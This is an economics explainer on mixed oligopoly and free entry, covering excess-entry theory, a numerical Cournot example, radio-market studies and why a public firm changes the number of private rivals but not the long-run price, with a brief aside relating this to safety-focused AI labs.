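# Free entry, excess entry and the public firm's effect on the number of competitors

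## Public firms, private rivals and free entry

A mixed oligopoly is a market in which a few firms compete and at least one is a public firm, which pursues social welfare, or a mix of welfare and profit, while its rivals pursue profit alone. Such markets are common. Haraguchi and Matsumura (2017), in *Firms’ Costs, Profits, Entries, and Innovation under Optimal Privatization Policy*, mention Japan Post, which competes with Yamato Transport and several other carriers for overnight parcels, and Japan's public financial institutions, which compete with private banks large and small. Economists have mostly studied these markets to decide whether a government should keep or sell its public firm. A simpler question is whether a market ends up with fewer competitors, more, or the same number when a public firm joins it.

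Whether an entrant replaces a competitor or adds one now also matters for safety-motivated AI labs, which work at or near the frontier of capability with the stated purpose of lowering the risks of AI. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) defends Anthropic's decision to build a technology it considers dangerous as a "calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier. The bet looks better if such a lab takes a place that another developer would have filled, and worse if it adds a competitor and so speeds up the dangerous technology, an outcome that Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) names as one to avoid.

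### The terms

Here, a firm's aim determines whether it is public. Poyago-Theotoky (2024), in *Mixed Oligopoly and Public Enterprises*, a survey of the field, uses the word for firms that the state owns in whole or part, but treats the objective as the important difference. A public firm maximizes some measure of social welfare, while a private firm maximizes profit. A national postal service that delivers parcels at cost is a familiar example of a public firm. The mathematics does not require state ownership. When OpenAI (2015) introduced itself as a non-profit, it said it hoped to become an institution that could "prioritize a good outcome for all over its own self-interest", which is close to the textbook objective of a public firm. The models assume that a firm acts on its stated aim.

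Welfare is consumer surplus plus the profits of all firms. If a customer would have paid 5 for a loaf of bread and gets it for 3, the customer is 2 better off. If the loaf cost the baker 1 to make, the baker is also 2 better off, and the loaf has added 4 to welfare. The price doesn't affect this total, only how the customer and baker divide it. If a model includes harm to third parties, such as smoke from the ovens, that harm is subtracted from welfare.

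In Cournot competition, firms compete by choosing how much to produce. For example, each baker in a town decides overnight how many loaves to bake, taking the other bakers' output as given, and in the morning the price adjusts so that all the bread sells. A profit-seeking baker bakes a little less because a bigger batch lowers the price of every loaf in it.

The entry cost is what a firm pays before it sells anything. For a bakery, this includes the oven and the shop lease, and it is the same however many loaves the bakery makes. Under free entry, anyone who expects to cover this cost opens a bakery, until the last one to enter just breaks even. Breaking even here means zero economic profit, where costs include an ordinary return on the money invested in the business.

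### A market with eight firms

In a numerical example, the price is 100 minus total output. A firm pays 150 to enter and *q*²/2 to produce *q* units, so one more unit costs it about *q* to make. That is roughly 5 when the firm is producing 5 units and roughly 10 when it is producing 10.

This example is the market that De Fraja and Delbono (1989) made standard in *Alternative Strategies of a Public Enterprise in Oligopoly*, with numbers in place of their algebraic symbols. Rising marginal costs leave room for private firms. If every unit cost the same to make at every firm, the public firm would expand until the price fell to that cost, and no private firm could make a profit, leaving a public monopoly. Under free entry, the problem arises even if the public firm's costs differ from its rivals'. Sato and Matsumura (2017) point out in *Shadow Cost of Public Funds and Privatization Policies*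 that a constant marginal cost at the public firm then leads to either a public monopoly or a purely private market, never a mixture. Most free-entry models of firms selling an identical product therefore assume rising marginal costs.

When all firms are private, an extra unit earns a firm the price *p*, minus the revenue it loses because the price drops slightly on the *q* units it was already selling. With this demand curve that loss is *q*, so the extra unit earns *p* − *q* and costs *q*. The firm increases output until the two are equal, at *q* = *p*/2.

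If *N* firms all do this, each produces 100/(*N* + 2) and earns a profit of 1.5*q*² − 150. Profit is zero when *q* is 10, which happens with eight firms. Total output is then 80 and the price is 20. Each firm takes in 200 and spends 50 on production and 150 on entry, so it breaks even. With seven firms, each would make about 35, so an eighth would enter, but with nine, each would lose about 26, so the ninth stays out.

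Consumer surplus is the area between the demand curve and the price, a triangle worth 80 × 80 / 2 = 3,200. Profits are zero, so welfare is also 3,200. (Eight happens to be more firms than a planner would choose, a problem known as excess entry.)

### One of the eight becomes a public firm

Now one of the eight firms maximizes welfare instead of profit, while the other seven stay as they are. The public firm keeps the same costs as before, because studies of whether public firms are less efficient than private ones have mixed results, as Poyago-Theotoky reports, and because equal costs ensure that none of the results below come from inefficiency.

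A firm that maximizes welfare ignores the effect of its output on its own revenue and produces until the value of the next unit to a buyer equals the cost of making it. Under this rule, called marginal-cost pricing, the public firm here produces *p* units, twice the *p*/2 of each private rival. Total output is *p* + 7*p*/2, or 4.5*p*, which must also equal 100 − *p*. The price is therefore 100/5.5, or about 18.2, so the public firm makes about 18.2 units and each rival makes about 9.1.

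Buyers gain about 147 from the lower price. The public firm, which used to break even, earns about 15. The seven rivals also used to break even, but each now loses about 26, or 182 in total. Welfare therefore falls by 20, to about 3,180, when the public firm aims only to maximize welfare, compared with a market where no firm has that aim.

The welfare loss of 20 comes from higher production costs. Output rises by 1.8 units, which buyers value at about 35, but total production cost rises by about 55 because output is now divided inefficiently among the firms. The public firm's last unit costs 18.2 to make, while a rival's costs 9.1. If the eight firms had split the same larger output equally, welfare would have risen to about 3,216.

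### Why aiming at welfare can lower it

When each rival makes 9.1 units, the public firm maximizes welfare by producing 18.2. The problem is that the rivals foresee a low price and cut back on units that were cheap to make. If they had kept producing 10 each, the public firm would have made 15 units, the price would have dropped to 15, and welfare would have risen to 3,225.

If the public firm could credibly promise to produce one unit less than 18.2, welfare would rise by about 7. The cut itself would reduce welfare very little, since buyers value the firm's last unit at just what it costs to produce. The rivals, expecting a slightly higher price, would together produce about 0.8 of a unit more, and each unit of theirs is worth about 9 more than it costs. The public firm cannot make this promise in the ordinary Cournot game, because all firms choose at once and, once the rivals have settled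 on their outputs, a welfare maximizer will always produce the extra unit.

The literature began more hopefully, with a 1966 paper in which William Merrill and Norman Schneider argued that a government could use a public firm to correct the failings of an oligopoly from inside, without taking over the industry or regulating it. Private firms with market power produce too little, a public firm produces more, and the price falls. All of this holds in the market above. In 1989, De Fraja and Delbono compared four regimes and found that, with enough firms in the market, a public firm that wants to maximize welfare does best to act as if it were maximizing profit. With eight firms in every case, the four regimes compare as follows.

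| Regime | Price | Output of the firm in question | Output of each other firm | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight firms maximize profit | 20.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 3,200 |
| One maximizes welfare, all choose at once | 18.2 | 18.2 | 9.1 | 3,180 |
| One maximizes welfare and commits to its output first | 19.6 | 12.0 | 9.8 | 3,202 |
| The government runs all eight | 11.1 | 11.1 | 11.1 | 3,244 |

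In theory, having the public firm run the whole sector gives the best result. Sato and Matsumura set that option aside, arguing that nationalizing a whole sector is often impossible or unwise, and that public firms without competitors might stop trying to cut their costs. The third row shows a public firm that can commit to its output in advance. It produces 12 units, far closer to the profit maximizer's 10 than to the 18.2 under marginal-cost pricing, and gives a slightly better result than either.

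In this example, three private rivals are enough for the public firm to reduce welfare. With one rival, welfare is 2,900, compared with 2,825 for two profit-maximizing firms. With two rivals, the public firm's advantage shrinks to 11. With three, welfare is 3,278, compared with 3,289 in an all-private market. Two private firms would charge 50 for a unit that costs 25 to make, so a public firm can correct a great deal of underproduction. Eight private firms already bring the price down to 20, which leaves less underproduction to correct, and more rivals cut their output in response to the public firm.

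Matsumura (1998), in *Partial privatization in mixed duopoly*, models a public firm that is owned jointly by the state and private shareholders and maximizes a weighted average of welfare and its own profit, rather than only one of them. The weight on profit, from 0 to 1, is the degree of privatization. With one private rival, and under moderate conditions, Matsumura found that the best weight lies strictly between 0 and 1. Lee, Matsumura and Sato (2017), in *A New Approach to Free Entry Markets in Mixed Oligopolies*, show that with any fixed number of private rivals, and with general demand and cost functions, the best weight is always above zero.

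In the numerical market a public firm with weight *α* on profit produces *p*/(1 + *α*), and the best weight against *n* rivals is *n*/(*n* + 4). For one rival that is 0.2, which raises welfare from 2,900 to about 2,914. For seven rivals it is 0.64, at which the public firm makes 12 units and welfare reaches 3,202, as in the third row of the table. Partial privatization substitutes for the missing promise because private shareholders give the firm a reason to produce less, and the rivals, knowing this, produce more. The best weight also rises with the number of rivals, as later papers have found in related models.

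*On the Effect of Bounded Rationality in Mixed Duopoly Markets* (2024) attributes to Cai and colleagues the lesson that a planner who wants the most welfare should not use welfare as its objective. It also criticizes this literature for overwhelmingly assuming that firms are fully rational and have unlimited power to compute the equilibrium. That criticism is fair in the eight-firm case, where the loss of 20 on 3,200 is well under one per cent and occurs only because seven rivals correctly foresee what the public firm will do. Had they not adjusted, welfare would have risen. The direction of the result is more robust than its size. Poyago-Theotoky cites later work in which it holds with several public firms, unequal costs and differentiated products.

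A more serious weakness is that the number of private rivals is fixed at seven. Merrill and Schneider subtitled their paper "A Short-Run Analysis", and the label fits every model in this part of the literature, because none includes entry or exit. Yet each of the seven rivals is losing 26. A firm that has already paid its 150 still takes in about 124 more than it spends on production, so it does better to stay open for now. But it will not pay another 150 when the oven wears out, and an eighth baker who expected the public firm would not have paid 150 to enter. Firms that lose money eventually leave, and the price of 18.2 lasts only as long as all seven stay.

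## Why free entry can bring in too many firms

Some of the seven loss-making rivals will leave. Whether their exit harms society depends on whether eight was a good number of firms. The figures below show the market in the numerical example with four to eight firms, setting the public firm aside so that every firm maximizes profit.

| Firms | Price | Output of each | Profit of each | Consumer surplus | Welfare |
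|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.3 | 16.7 | 267 | 2,222 | 3,289 |
| 5 | 28.6 | 14.3 | 156 | 2,551 | 3,332 |
| 6 | 25.0 | 12.5 | 84 | 2,813 | 3,319 |
| 7 | 22.2 | 11.1 | 35 | 3,025 | 3,271 |
| 8 | 20.0 | 10.0 | 0 | 3,200 | 3,200 |

Welfare peaks at five firms, but free entry brings in eight. The sixth firm earns a profit of 84 and lowers welfare by 13. The eighth earns nothing and lowers welfare by 71. Together, the three surplus firms lower welfare by about 132, or 4 per cent of its level with five firms.

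### What the eighth firm adds

The eighth firm makes 10 units, but total output rises by only 2.2 because the other seven each cut back from 11.1 units to 10. Buyers value the extra 2.2 units at about 47. Production costs across the market fall by about 32, because each firm's marginal cost rises with its output, which makes it cheaper to spread production over eight firms than over seven. The total gain is about 79, which is less than the 150 it cost to set up the eighth firm.

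The firm enters anyway because it breaks even. But 7.8 of its 10 units replace units that the other firms would have sold. Those 7.8 units sell for about 156 at the going price, and the other firms could have made them for 82. Economists use the term "business stealing" for the part of an entrant's sales that comes from existing firms and is no gain to society. It is legal and ordinary, and the entrant has no reason to count the profit that its rivals lose.

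### The theorem

By the early 1980s, several economists had found too much entry in particular models. Mankiw and Whinston (1986), in *Free entry and social inefficiency*, showed that the result follows from a few conditions, however firms behave after entering. The firms must be identical, sell an identical product and each pay an entry cost. As more firms enter, total output must rise and each firm's output must fall (the business-stealing condition). The price must also stay above marginal cost.

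Economists compare free entry with the choice of a planner who can set the number of firms but not their output or prices. They call this restricted choice the second best.

Suppose there are *N* firms, each producing *q* at a production cost of *c*(*q*), and each has paid an entry cost *K*. Welfare is what buyers would pay for the total output *Nq*, less all production and entry costs. One more firm adds its own *q* units, but it also changes the output of each existing firm by d*q*/d*N*, which is negative. Writing *p* for the price and *c*′ for marginal cost, the change in welfare is

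*p*(*q* + *N* d*q*/d*N*) − *c*(*q*) − *N* *c*′ d*q*/d*N* − *K*

and collecting the terms gives

[*pq* − *c*(*q*) − *K*] + *N*(*p* − *c*′) d*q*/d*N*.

The expression in square brackets is the entrant's profit. The rest is the business-stealing term, which is the number of firms times the gap between price and marginal cost times the amount by which each firm cuts back. Under free entry the last firm's profit is zero, so only the negative business-stealing term is left, and welfare would rise if there were slightly fewer firms. At the planner's preferred number, the two terms sum to zero, so profit must still be positive. Since profit per firm falls as firms enter, free entry always brings in more firms than the planner would choose.

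With eight firms in the numerical market, the price is 20, marginal cost is 10, and each firm cuts its output at a rate of one unit per entrant. The business-stealing term is therefore 8 × 10 × 1 = 80. This is the rate of change at exactly eight firms, and it falls between the 71 that the eighth firm costs and the 87 that a ninth would cost.

The formula also shows what each premise does. If existing firms did not cut output in response to entry, d*q*/d*N* would be zero and the entrant's profit would equal its contribution to welfare. If price equalled marginal cost, the entrant would still take sales from others, but those sales would be worth exactly what they cost to make, so its profit would again equal its contribution to welfare. If existing firms produced more in response to entry, the term would change sign and too few firms would enter.

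The number of surplus firms is a poor measure of the harm from excess entry, because without an entry cost an extra firm would waste nothing. Mankiw and Whinston prove that the welfare loss approaches zero as the entry cost does, provided that competition drives the price towards marginal cost as the number of firms grows. The number of surplus firms can still grow without limit. If entry in the numerical market cost 1.5 instead of 150, free entry would bring in 98 firms where 58 would be best, but the loss would be only about half of one per cent of welfare.

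In their own example, demand is a straight line and marginal cost is constant. When three firms would be best, seven enter, and the loss is 7.8 per cent of the area between the demand curve and marginal cost. When eight would be best, twenty-six enter, and the loss is 3.8 per cent. Here too, the loss shrinks as the number of excess firms grows.

Suzumura and Kiyono (1987), in *Entry Barriers and Economic Welfare*, reached the same conclusion for a broad class of Cournot-like markets. They also found that free entry brings in more firms than a stronger government would choose, one that could both set the number of firms and make them price at marginal cost. In the numerical market, such a government would choose five firms producing 16.7 units each, for a welfare of about 3,417.

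Mankiw and Whinston assumed that marginal cost never falls as a firm expands, which rules out many industries where larger firms produce more cheaply. Amir, De Castro and Koutsougeras (2014), in *Free entry versus socially optimal entry*, relaxed this assumption for Cournot markets to allow a limited degree of increasing returns. Compared with the number a government controlling only entry would choose, too many firms still enter if entry makes existing firms cut output, and too few if it makes them expand. Compared with the number chosen by a government that also controls output, they found that too many firms enter whether or not there is business stealing. They also give an example in which free entry brings in the same number of firms as a government controlling only entry would choose, so the excess-entry theorem is best read as "at least as many" unless its conditions hold strictly.

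### Excess entry is not the same as low prices

A market can have too many firms even when competition leaves the price well above the cost of making another unit. In the numerical market, the price with eight firms is 20, twice that cost, so buyers would gain from more output. Cutting the number of firms to five would reduce output, raise the price to 28.6 and lower consumer surplus by 649. Welfare would improve only because the firms would gain more than the buyers would lose.

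The tougher the competition after entry, the fewer firms can cover their entry costs, so fewer enter. *Entry games and free entry equilibria* (2019), a handbook chapter, derives this relationship in general form. The next table applies it to the numerical market. Price takers are firms that treat the price as given, so they price at marginal cost. The cartel divides its output equally among its members and lets anyone join.

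| Behaviour after entry | Firms that enter | Best number of firms | Price under free entry | Welfare under free entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price taking | 4 | 5 | 20.0 | 3,400 |
| Cournot competition | 8 | 5 | 20.0 | 3,200 |
| Cartel | 16 | 3 | 51.5 | 1,200 |

The cartel has the highest price and by far the largest excess of firms. Firms keep entering to share the monopoly profit until entry costs use up nearly all of it. Price takers and Cournot competitors reach the same price and the same total output of 80, so the two markets are the same for buyers. The difference of 200 in welfare comes entirely from costs, because eight firms pay entry costs to supply what four could have supplied.

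It would also be a mistake to equate excess entry with duplication. Five firms pay the entry cost five times over, and a planner whose only aim was to avoid duplication would allow one firm, which would charge 66.7 and bring welfare down to about 2,072. The fifth entry cost of 150 is worth paying because it buys a lower price and cheaper production. Duplication becomes excessive only when the next entry cost buys less than it takes, as happens here with the sixth firm. (Research races, in which several firms pay to discover the same thing, add a form of duplication that this model leaves out.)

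*Free Entry and Welfare with Different Firms* (Galera, Rodríguez-Tejedo and Molero, 2012) suggests testing for excess entry by looking at average cost across the industry, including entry costs. If the existing firms are barely breaking even, entry is excessive when it raises that average. In the numerical market, average cost per unit is 17.6 with five firms, 19.1 with seven and 20 with eight. The test has a practical advantage because a regulator may be able to observe average costs but can hardly observe business stealing.

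### Taxes, permits and rents

Mankiw and Whinston note that a government could raise welfare with an entry tax, such as a licence fee. In the numerical market, a fee of 100 would raise the private cost of entry to 250, and five firms would enter. Welfare would be 3,332, including the 500 the government collects. But the government has to know the market well to set the right fee. With a fee of 300, only three firms would enter and welfare would be 3,150, lower than with no fee. Another possible remedy is a public firm that displaces private ones.

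Kim (2001), in *Excess Entry, Entry Regulation, and Entrant's Incentive*, objects to any limit on the number of firms. A firm that needs permission to enter will produce more than its Cournot output to get it, as long as entry remains profitable. Kim would therefore admit any firm that produces enough for its entry to raise welfare. This works like price regulation because it reduces the gap between price and marginal cost that makes business stealing harmful. The regulator must be able to hold the firm to its promised output after entry.

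In the numerical market with eight identical firms, an entry tax reduces total output. Bisceglia, Padilla and colleagues (2024), in *On excessive entry in Bayes‐Cournot oligopoly*, study firms that each know their own marginal cost but not their rivals'. In their model, a modest entry cost raises both expected output and welfare, and consumers may gain too. The trade-off between buyers and firms in the numerical market therefore depends on the firms being identical.

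The fee of 300 also helps explain many of the known exceptions to the theorem. In *Business Stealing + Economic Rent = Insufficient Entry?*, De Pinto, Goerke and Palermo survey models in which too few firms enter despite business stealing, and find that in most of them the reason is that firms pay a rent. This payment lowers their profit but is no cost to society, because someone else receives it. Suppose a landlord owns every suitable site and charges each firm 300 more than the site is worth in any other use. The landlord gains what the firms lose, so welfare at any given number of firms is unchanged, but only three firms enter. If the rent is large enough, it outweighs business stealing and too few firms enter.

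### Firms with different costs

The theorem requires identical firms, which real industries seldom have. When costs differ, taking business from a high-cost firm can be beneficial. Galera and colleagues show that entry by high-cost firms can also be too low, even when an entrant takes some of its sales from other firms.

In their example, one established firm makes each unit for 1, while entrants need 12 per unit and pay an entry cost of 1. Buyers always spend 625 in total. With two entrants, the price is 12.5 and each entrant breaks even. The best number of entrants is about six, even though each one's unit cost is twelve times the established firm's. Entrants take business from one another, but more entry helps because the established firm responds by producing more, from 46 units with two entrants to about 47 with six. Each extra unit it makes costs 1 and is worth more than 12 to buyers.

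A twelvefold difference in cost is extreme, but Galera and colleagues get the same result with entrants' costs only about 22 per cent higher when demand is more sensitive to price. They present these cases as counterexamples and acknowledge that most common models still produce excess entry. The welfare gain is also small. Moving from two entrants to six raises welfare by roughly 9, against total spending of 625. The example does show that an outsider cannot conclude that an industry has too many firms just from observing high margins, entry costs and business stealing.

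### When the right number is small

Because the number of firms must be a whole number, free entry can leave a market one firm short. If entry in the numerical market cost 2,000, no firm would enter, because a single firm would earn only 1,667 before paying that cost. Yet the firm would be worth 2,222 to society before the entry cost, because buyers would gain a surplus of 556 that it could not collect. The shortfall is milder under price taking in the table above, where a fifth firm would raise welfare from 3,400 to 3,417 but stays out because it would lose 11.

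Mankiw and Whinston prove that, under their conditions, free entry never leaves a market more than one firm short of the best number. One firm can still matter a great deal when the best number is two. Suppose a lone firm would charge the monopoly price, but a second would set off a price war that drove the price down to marginal cost. The second firm could never recover its entry cost, however small, so it would stay out and the monopoly would last. With straight-line demand and constant marginal cost, the loss approaches a quarter of the surplus the market could generate as the entry cost approaches zero.

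### Variety

So far we have assumed that every firm sells the same thing. If the eighth bakery in a town is the first to sell rye bread, some customers will value a rye loaf at much more than its price, and the baker collects none of the difference. Mankiw and Whinston account for this uncollected benefit by adding a term to the formula. The term is positive whenever consumers like variety, so it offsets the effect of business stealing.

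The eighth firm in the numerical market lowers welfare by 71. By a rough calculation, its entry would do no harm if its product were different enough to give buyers an extra 71 of benefit that they did not pay for, with everyone's output unchanged. That is a little over a third of the firm's revenue of 200, which does not seem far-fetched for a product that some people strongly prefer.

Theory does not settle which effect is larger, so finding out for a particular industry requires measuring both. Michael Spence found in 1976 that the variety effect is always larger under one widely used model of demand, so too few firms enter. Mankiw and Whinston report that Koenker and Perry later kept this model of demand, changed how firms respond to one another, and found excess entry in some cases. They also found a different model of demand under which the business-stealing effect is always larger.

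### Too many radio stations?

Steven Berry and Joel Waldfogel tried to do this for American commercial radio. The industry is convenient to study because nearly all of a station's costs are fixed and serving another listener costs it nothing. The price advertisers pay for a listener is therefore far above marginal cost, and a station that mainly attracts its rivals' audiences adds running costs but little benefit.

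Berry and Waldfogel (1996), in *Free Entry and Social Inefficiency in Radio Broadcasting*, used data on advertising prices, station numbers and listening in 135 US metropolitan markets. They compared cities with many stations to cities with few to estimate how much another station raises total listening and how it changes revenue. They could not observe the stations' costs, so they inferred them from entry. If a city has twenty stations, the twentieth must be covering its costs and a twenty-first would not, so the cost of a station lies between the revenue per station with twenty and with twenty-one. They then calculated how many stations would maximize the combined gains of broadcasters and advertisers.

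Berry and Waldfogel (1999) put the loss from free entry at 45 per cent of industry revenue, compared with 40 per cent in their working paper. Both figures are far above the 4 per cent of welfare lost in the numerical market, though that percentage has a different base. The study found about four times as many stations as would have been best for broadcasters and advertisers.

The cost estimate depends heavily on the assumption that entry is free. American stations need a federal licence, and where licences were scarce, another station might have been profitable but unable to enter. In that case, the true cost of a station is lower than the estimate and the waste is smaller.

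The 1999 study also treats the stations in a city as interchangeable, apart from a general allowance for listeners' tastes. In *Optimal Product Variety in Radio Markets* (2015), Berry, Eizenberg and Waldfogel used 2001 data from 163 markets and distinguished stations by format, such as country, rock or news. When they applied the old method to the new data, they again found that about 74 per cent of stations were surplus. When they allowed for formats, the figure fell to about 50 per cent. The average market had 19.6 stations, and the optimal number was 9.8. Listeners moved less readily between stations in the model with formats, which means less business stealing, but the two models differ in other ways and Berry and colleagues do not attribute the whole change to this. They also point to earlier work showing that the wave of radio mergers after 1996 reduced station entry but increased the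 variety of programming.

All of these estimates leave out radio's value to listeners, which can't be inferred from a price because listening is free. Berry and Waldfogel calculated in 1999 that free entry would be optimal if an extra hour of listening were worth about three times as much to the listener as to advertisers. Advertisers paid 4.5 cents for an hour of one person's listening, so the break-even value is around 14 cents an hour. Radio may have been worth at least that much to listeners.

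Berry and colleagues argue that there were probably too many radio stations, even counting the benefit to listeners. Cutting the stations to the number that suits broadcasters and advertisers would gain those two groups $1.8 billion a year and leave about 6 million fewer people listening. Each lost listener would need to value a year of radio at $299 to cancel the gain, while a basic satellite radio subscription cost about $174. The comparison is weak because people who decline to pay $174 for satellite radio when free stations are available show only how they value the upgrade. They may value keeping the free stations much more. People who keep listening after losing their favourite station are also worse off.

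A further calculation counts the loss of variety to everyone. This loss would cancel the $1.8 billion gain only if each New Yorker aged twelve or over valued access to the city's radio at about $44 a year. Berry and colleagues consider that a lot for a city where under 15 per cent of people are listening at a given time, but it is less than a dollar a week, so the case for halving the number of stations is doubtful. The case for a small cut is stronger. Even if listeners value radio that highly, closing one of New York's four rock stations would cost them $5.3 million a year but benefit broadcasters and advertisers by $6.4 million.

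## Why a public firm changes the number of rivals but not the price

Once one of the seven loss-making private firms leaves, the price rises from 18.2 back to 20, its level before the eighth firm became public. Long-run neutrality means that the price would still end up at 20 if the public firm had different costs or a different aim, and only the number of private rivals would change.

### Two equations and two unknowns

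Under free entry, each private firm makes the output that earns it the most, and the most it can earn just covers its costs. Let *q* be the output of one private firm and *Q* the output of the whole market, including the public firm's. In the numerical market the price is 100 − *Q*. One more unit brings a private firm 100 − *Q* − *q* and costs it *q* to make, so the two conditions are

100 − *Q* − *q* = *q*

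(100 − *Q*)*q* − *q*²/2 = 150.

Both equations also held when all eight firms were private, so the solution is still a *q* of 10, a *Q* of 80 and a price of 20. The public firm's own output, costs and aim appear in neither equation, so they cannot change the solution.

Lee and colleagues prove this for general demand and cost curves. With *c* and *K* again for production and entry costs, and *p*′(*Q*) for the change in price when total output rises by a unit, the two conditions become

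*p*(*Q*) + *p*′(*Q*)*q* = *c*′(*q*)

*p*(*Q*)*q* = *c*(*q*) + *K*.

Their public firm may put any weight on profit, and its costs may differ from those of its rivals. Neither affects *q* or *Q*.

The argument also depends on the equations having only one solution, which they do because the most a private firm can earn falls as total output *Q* rises. In the numerical market, this maximum is 0.375 × (100 − *Q*)² before the entry cost of 150. It is about 165 when total output is 79 units, so another firm would enter, and about 135 at 81 units, so firms would leave. Firms have no reason to enter or leave only at 80 units, where the maximum equals the entry cost.

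What remains is to count the private firms. They make whatever part of the 80 units the public firm does not, at 10 units each. If the public firm's output is *q*₀, the number of private firms is

*n* = (*Q* − *q*₀)/*q*.

A public firm that makes 20 units therefore has (80 − 20)/10 = 6 private rivals. Without it there would be eight private firms, so it displaces two. In general, each unit the public firm makes replaces one private unit, so the number of private firms displaced is the public firm's output divided by the output of one private firm.

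### How the price gets back to 20

When the first of the seven rivals closes, the price rises to 20. The remaining six each increase output from 9.1 units back to 10 and break even, while the public firm, still pricing at marginal cost, increases its output from 18.2 units to 20. If a second rival also closed, the price would rise to 22.2 and the remaining five would each make a profit of 35, which would attract a replacement.

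In a growing town, the public firm keeps out the baker who would have opened next, so no existing bakery has to close. The price recovers as demand grows. An observer who sees no private firm fail might wrongly conclude that the public firm displaced nobody.

Buyers gain about 147 only while the seventh rival stays open. Once it closes, consumer surplus returns to 3,200. The private firms break even before and after. The only lasting gain is in the public firm's profit, which rises from 0 to 50.

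The next table varies the public firm's aim and leaves every firm's costs as they were.

| Aim of the public firm | Its output | Private rivals | Price | Its profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | 10 | 7 | 20 | 0 |
| Welfare | 20 | 6 | 20 | 50 |
| The most output it can make without a loss | 30 | 5 | 20 | 0 |
| National welfare, when all its rivals are foreign | 50 | 3 | 20 | −400 |

The third row follows *Mixed oligopoly, public firm behavior, and free private entry* (Bennett and La Manna, 2012), which studies a public firm that maximizes its output but must break even. The paper finds that total output, total costs and welfare are the same with the public firm as without it. In the numerical market, the public firm spends 600 to make 30 units and the five private firms spend 1,000 to make 50. Without the public firm, eight private firms would make the same total of 80 units for the same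 1,600.

The last row shows a case from Lee and colleagues in which the public firm ignores its rivals' profits because they go abroad. Taking its rivals' output as given, the public firm produces more to try to lower the price and keep that money at home. Its fiftieth unit costs 50 to make and sells for 20. But under free entry the foreign firms earn no profit anyway, so the public firm loses 400 without reducing the outflow, and buyers still pay 20.

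Buyers would not notice waste at the public firm either. If it cost the public firm *q*² to make *q* units, twice what its rivals pay, a firm pricing at marginal cost would make 10 units and lose 50. Seven private rivals would supply the rest, and the price would still be 20. The public firm's owner would bear the whole loss. In a market with free entry, price is therefore a poor guide to how well a public firm is run. It is also no guide to what the firm should do, although Matsumura and Kanda (2005) find in *Mixed Oligopoly at Free Entry Markets* that free entry overturns the earlier advice on that question.

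A very large public sector might still affect the two equations by changing wages and therefore its rivals' costs. *Mixed Oligopoly and Privatization in General Equilibrium* (Fujiwara, 2015) models a whole economy in which firms in many industries hire from a single labour market. When the number of private firms is fixed, privatization reduces the demand for labour and the wage falls. But when private firms can enter, the entrants hire as many workers as the public firms let go, and the wage, prices and industry output stay the same.

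The prices match exactly partly because public and private firms in Fujiwara's model need the same labour for each unit, and because entry uses no labour. If setting up a firm required workers, each extra entrant would push up the wage. Fujiwara calls the results too extreme to be of much use in policymaking.

### When only the sum matters

Anderson, Erkal and Piccinin (2014), in *Aggregative Oligopoly Games with Entry*, show that the result depends on few features of the numerical market. They study aggregative games, such as Cournot competition, in which each firm's profit depends only on its own action and the sum of all firms' actions. A baker who makes 10 loaves earns the same whether the other 70 come from seven small bakeries or one large one.

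Their proof uses the inclusive best reply, a function that the game theorist Reinhard Selten introduced in 1970. An ordinary best reply is a firm's best output given the output of the others. In the numerical example, it is (100 − 70)/3 = 10 when the others make 70. An inclusive best reply is the output that is best for a firm when the market total, including its own output, is *Q*. In the example, it is (100 − *Q*)/2, which is also 10 when *Q* is 80.

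The second form is useful because a firm's best attainable profit then depends only on the total. Anderson and colleagues show that this profit falls as the total rises, under two main conditions. A firm's profit must fall when its rivals do more, and the firm must not respond by cutting back so far that the total falls. A new firm then breaks even at only one total, and free entry brings the market to that total however much the established firms differ from one another.

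The result therefore applies to any change in an established firm, including one that makes it less aggressive and so leaves room for rivals instead of displacing them. Suppose that two of the eight private firms merge and keep both bakeries open. The merged firm cuts output at each bakery to protect sales at the other, and the price rises to 21.4. The higher price attracts entrants until it falls back to 20. The merged firm then makes 13.3 units, down from the 20 that the two firms made separately, and it loses about 78.

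In the short run, rivals' responses matter a great deal. Cournot competitors produce less when one firm produces more, while firms that compete on price usually answer a price cut with cuts of their own. In the long run, both kinds of rival return to their original output or price, because the total they respond to has not changed.

*Aggregative games and oligopoly theory* (Anderson, Erkal and Piccinin, 2019) replaces the marginal entrants with a fringe of firms so small that each ignores its own effect on the total. Neutrality still holds, so it does not depend on entrants being large enough to act strategically.

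A public firm that leaves total output unchanged can still change other outcomes. Anderson and colleagues give pollution as an exception to neutrality, because the harm depends on which firms make the output. Suppose that private bakeries do 1 unit of harm for each unit of bread they make, and that the public bakery is clean. Eight private bakeries making 80 units of bread do 80 units of harm. If the public bakery makes 20 of those 80 units, the harm falls to 60, although buyers see the same price and the same amount of bread. If the public bakery instead polluted more per unit than its rivals, total harm would rise as it displaced more of them.

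### Products that differ

Most firms sell slightly different products from their rivals and set prices instead of quantities. The sum of outputs or prices is then often the wrong sum to use, but another sum works for some models of demand.

In the logit model, which economists widely use to estimate demand, a product with quality *s* and price *p* has a score of exp((*s* − *p*)/*μ*), where *μ* is larger when people's tastes vary more. A product's share of customers is its score divided by the sum of all scores, including a score for buying nothing. A firm can work out its sales and profit from its own score and the sum. Since it controls its score through its price, the game is aggregative.

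Suppose nine bakeries and the option of buying nothing each have a score of 1. The sum is 10, and each bakery sells to a tenth of the town. One bakery becomes public and cuts its price until its score is 3, roughly the score it would have if it priced at a constant marginal cost. The sum rises to 12, and the other eight lose customers and no longer cover their entry costs. After two of them leave, the sum is back to 10. The public bakery now serves 30 per cent of the town, and the six remaining private bakeries each serve 10 per cent at their old price.

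Buyers in this model gain from cheaper bread at the public bakery and lose from having two fewer bakeries to choose from. The gain and the loss cancel exactly, because the benefit to buyers depends only on the sum of the scores, which does not change. With differentiated products, then, the average price falls, but the combined value of price and variety to buyers stays the same.

The constant elasticity of substitution (CES) model, standard in international trade theory, works the same way. A product's score is its price raised to a negative power, so a cheaper product again has a higher score.

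In both models, the ratio of two products' sales depends only on their own prices, so a new product takes the same fraction of sales from every other product. This property is called the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Anderson and colleagues prove that, when firms compete on price and buyers' incomes do not affect demand for the product, buyers' welfare depends on the sum alone if and only if demand has this property.

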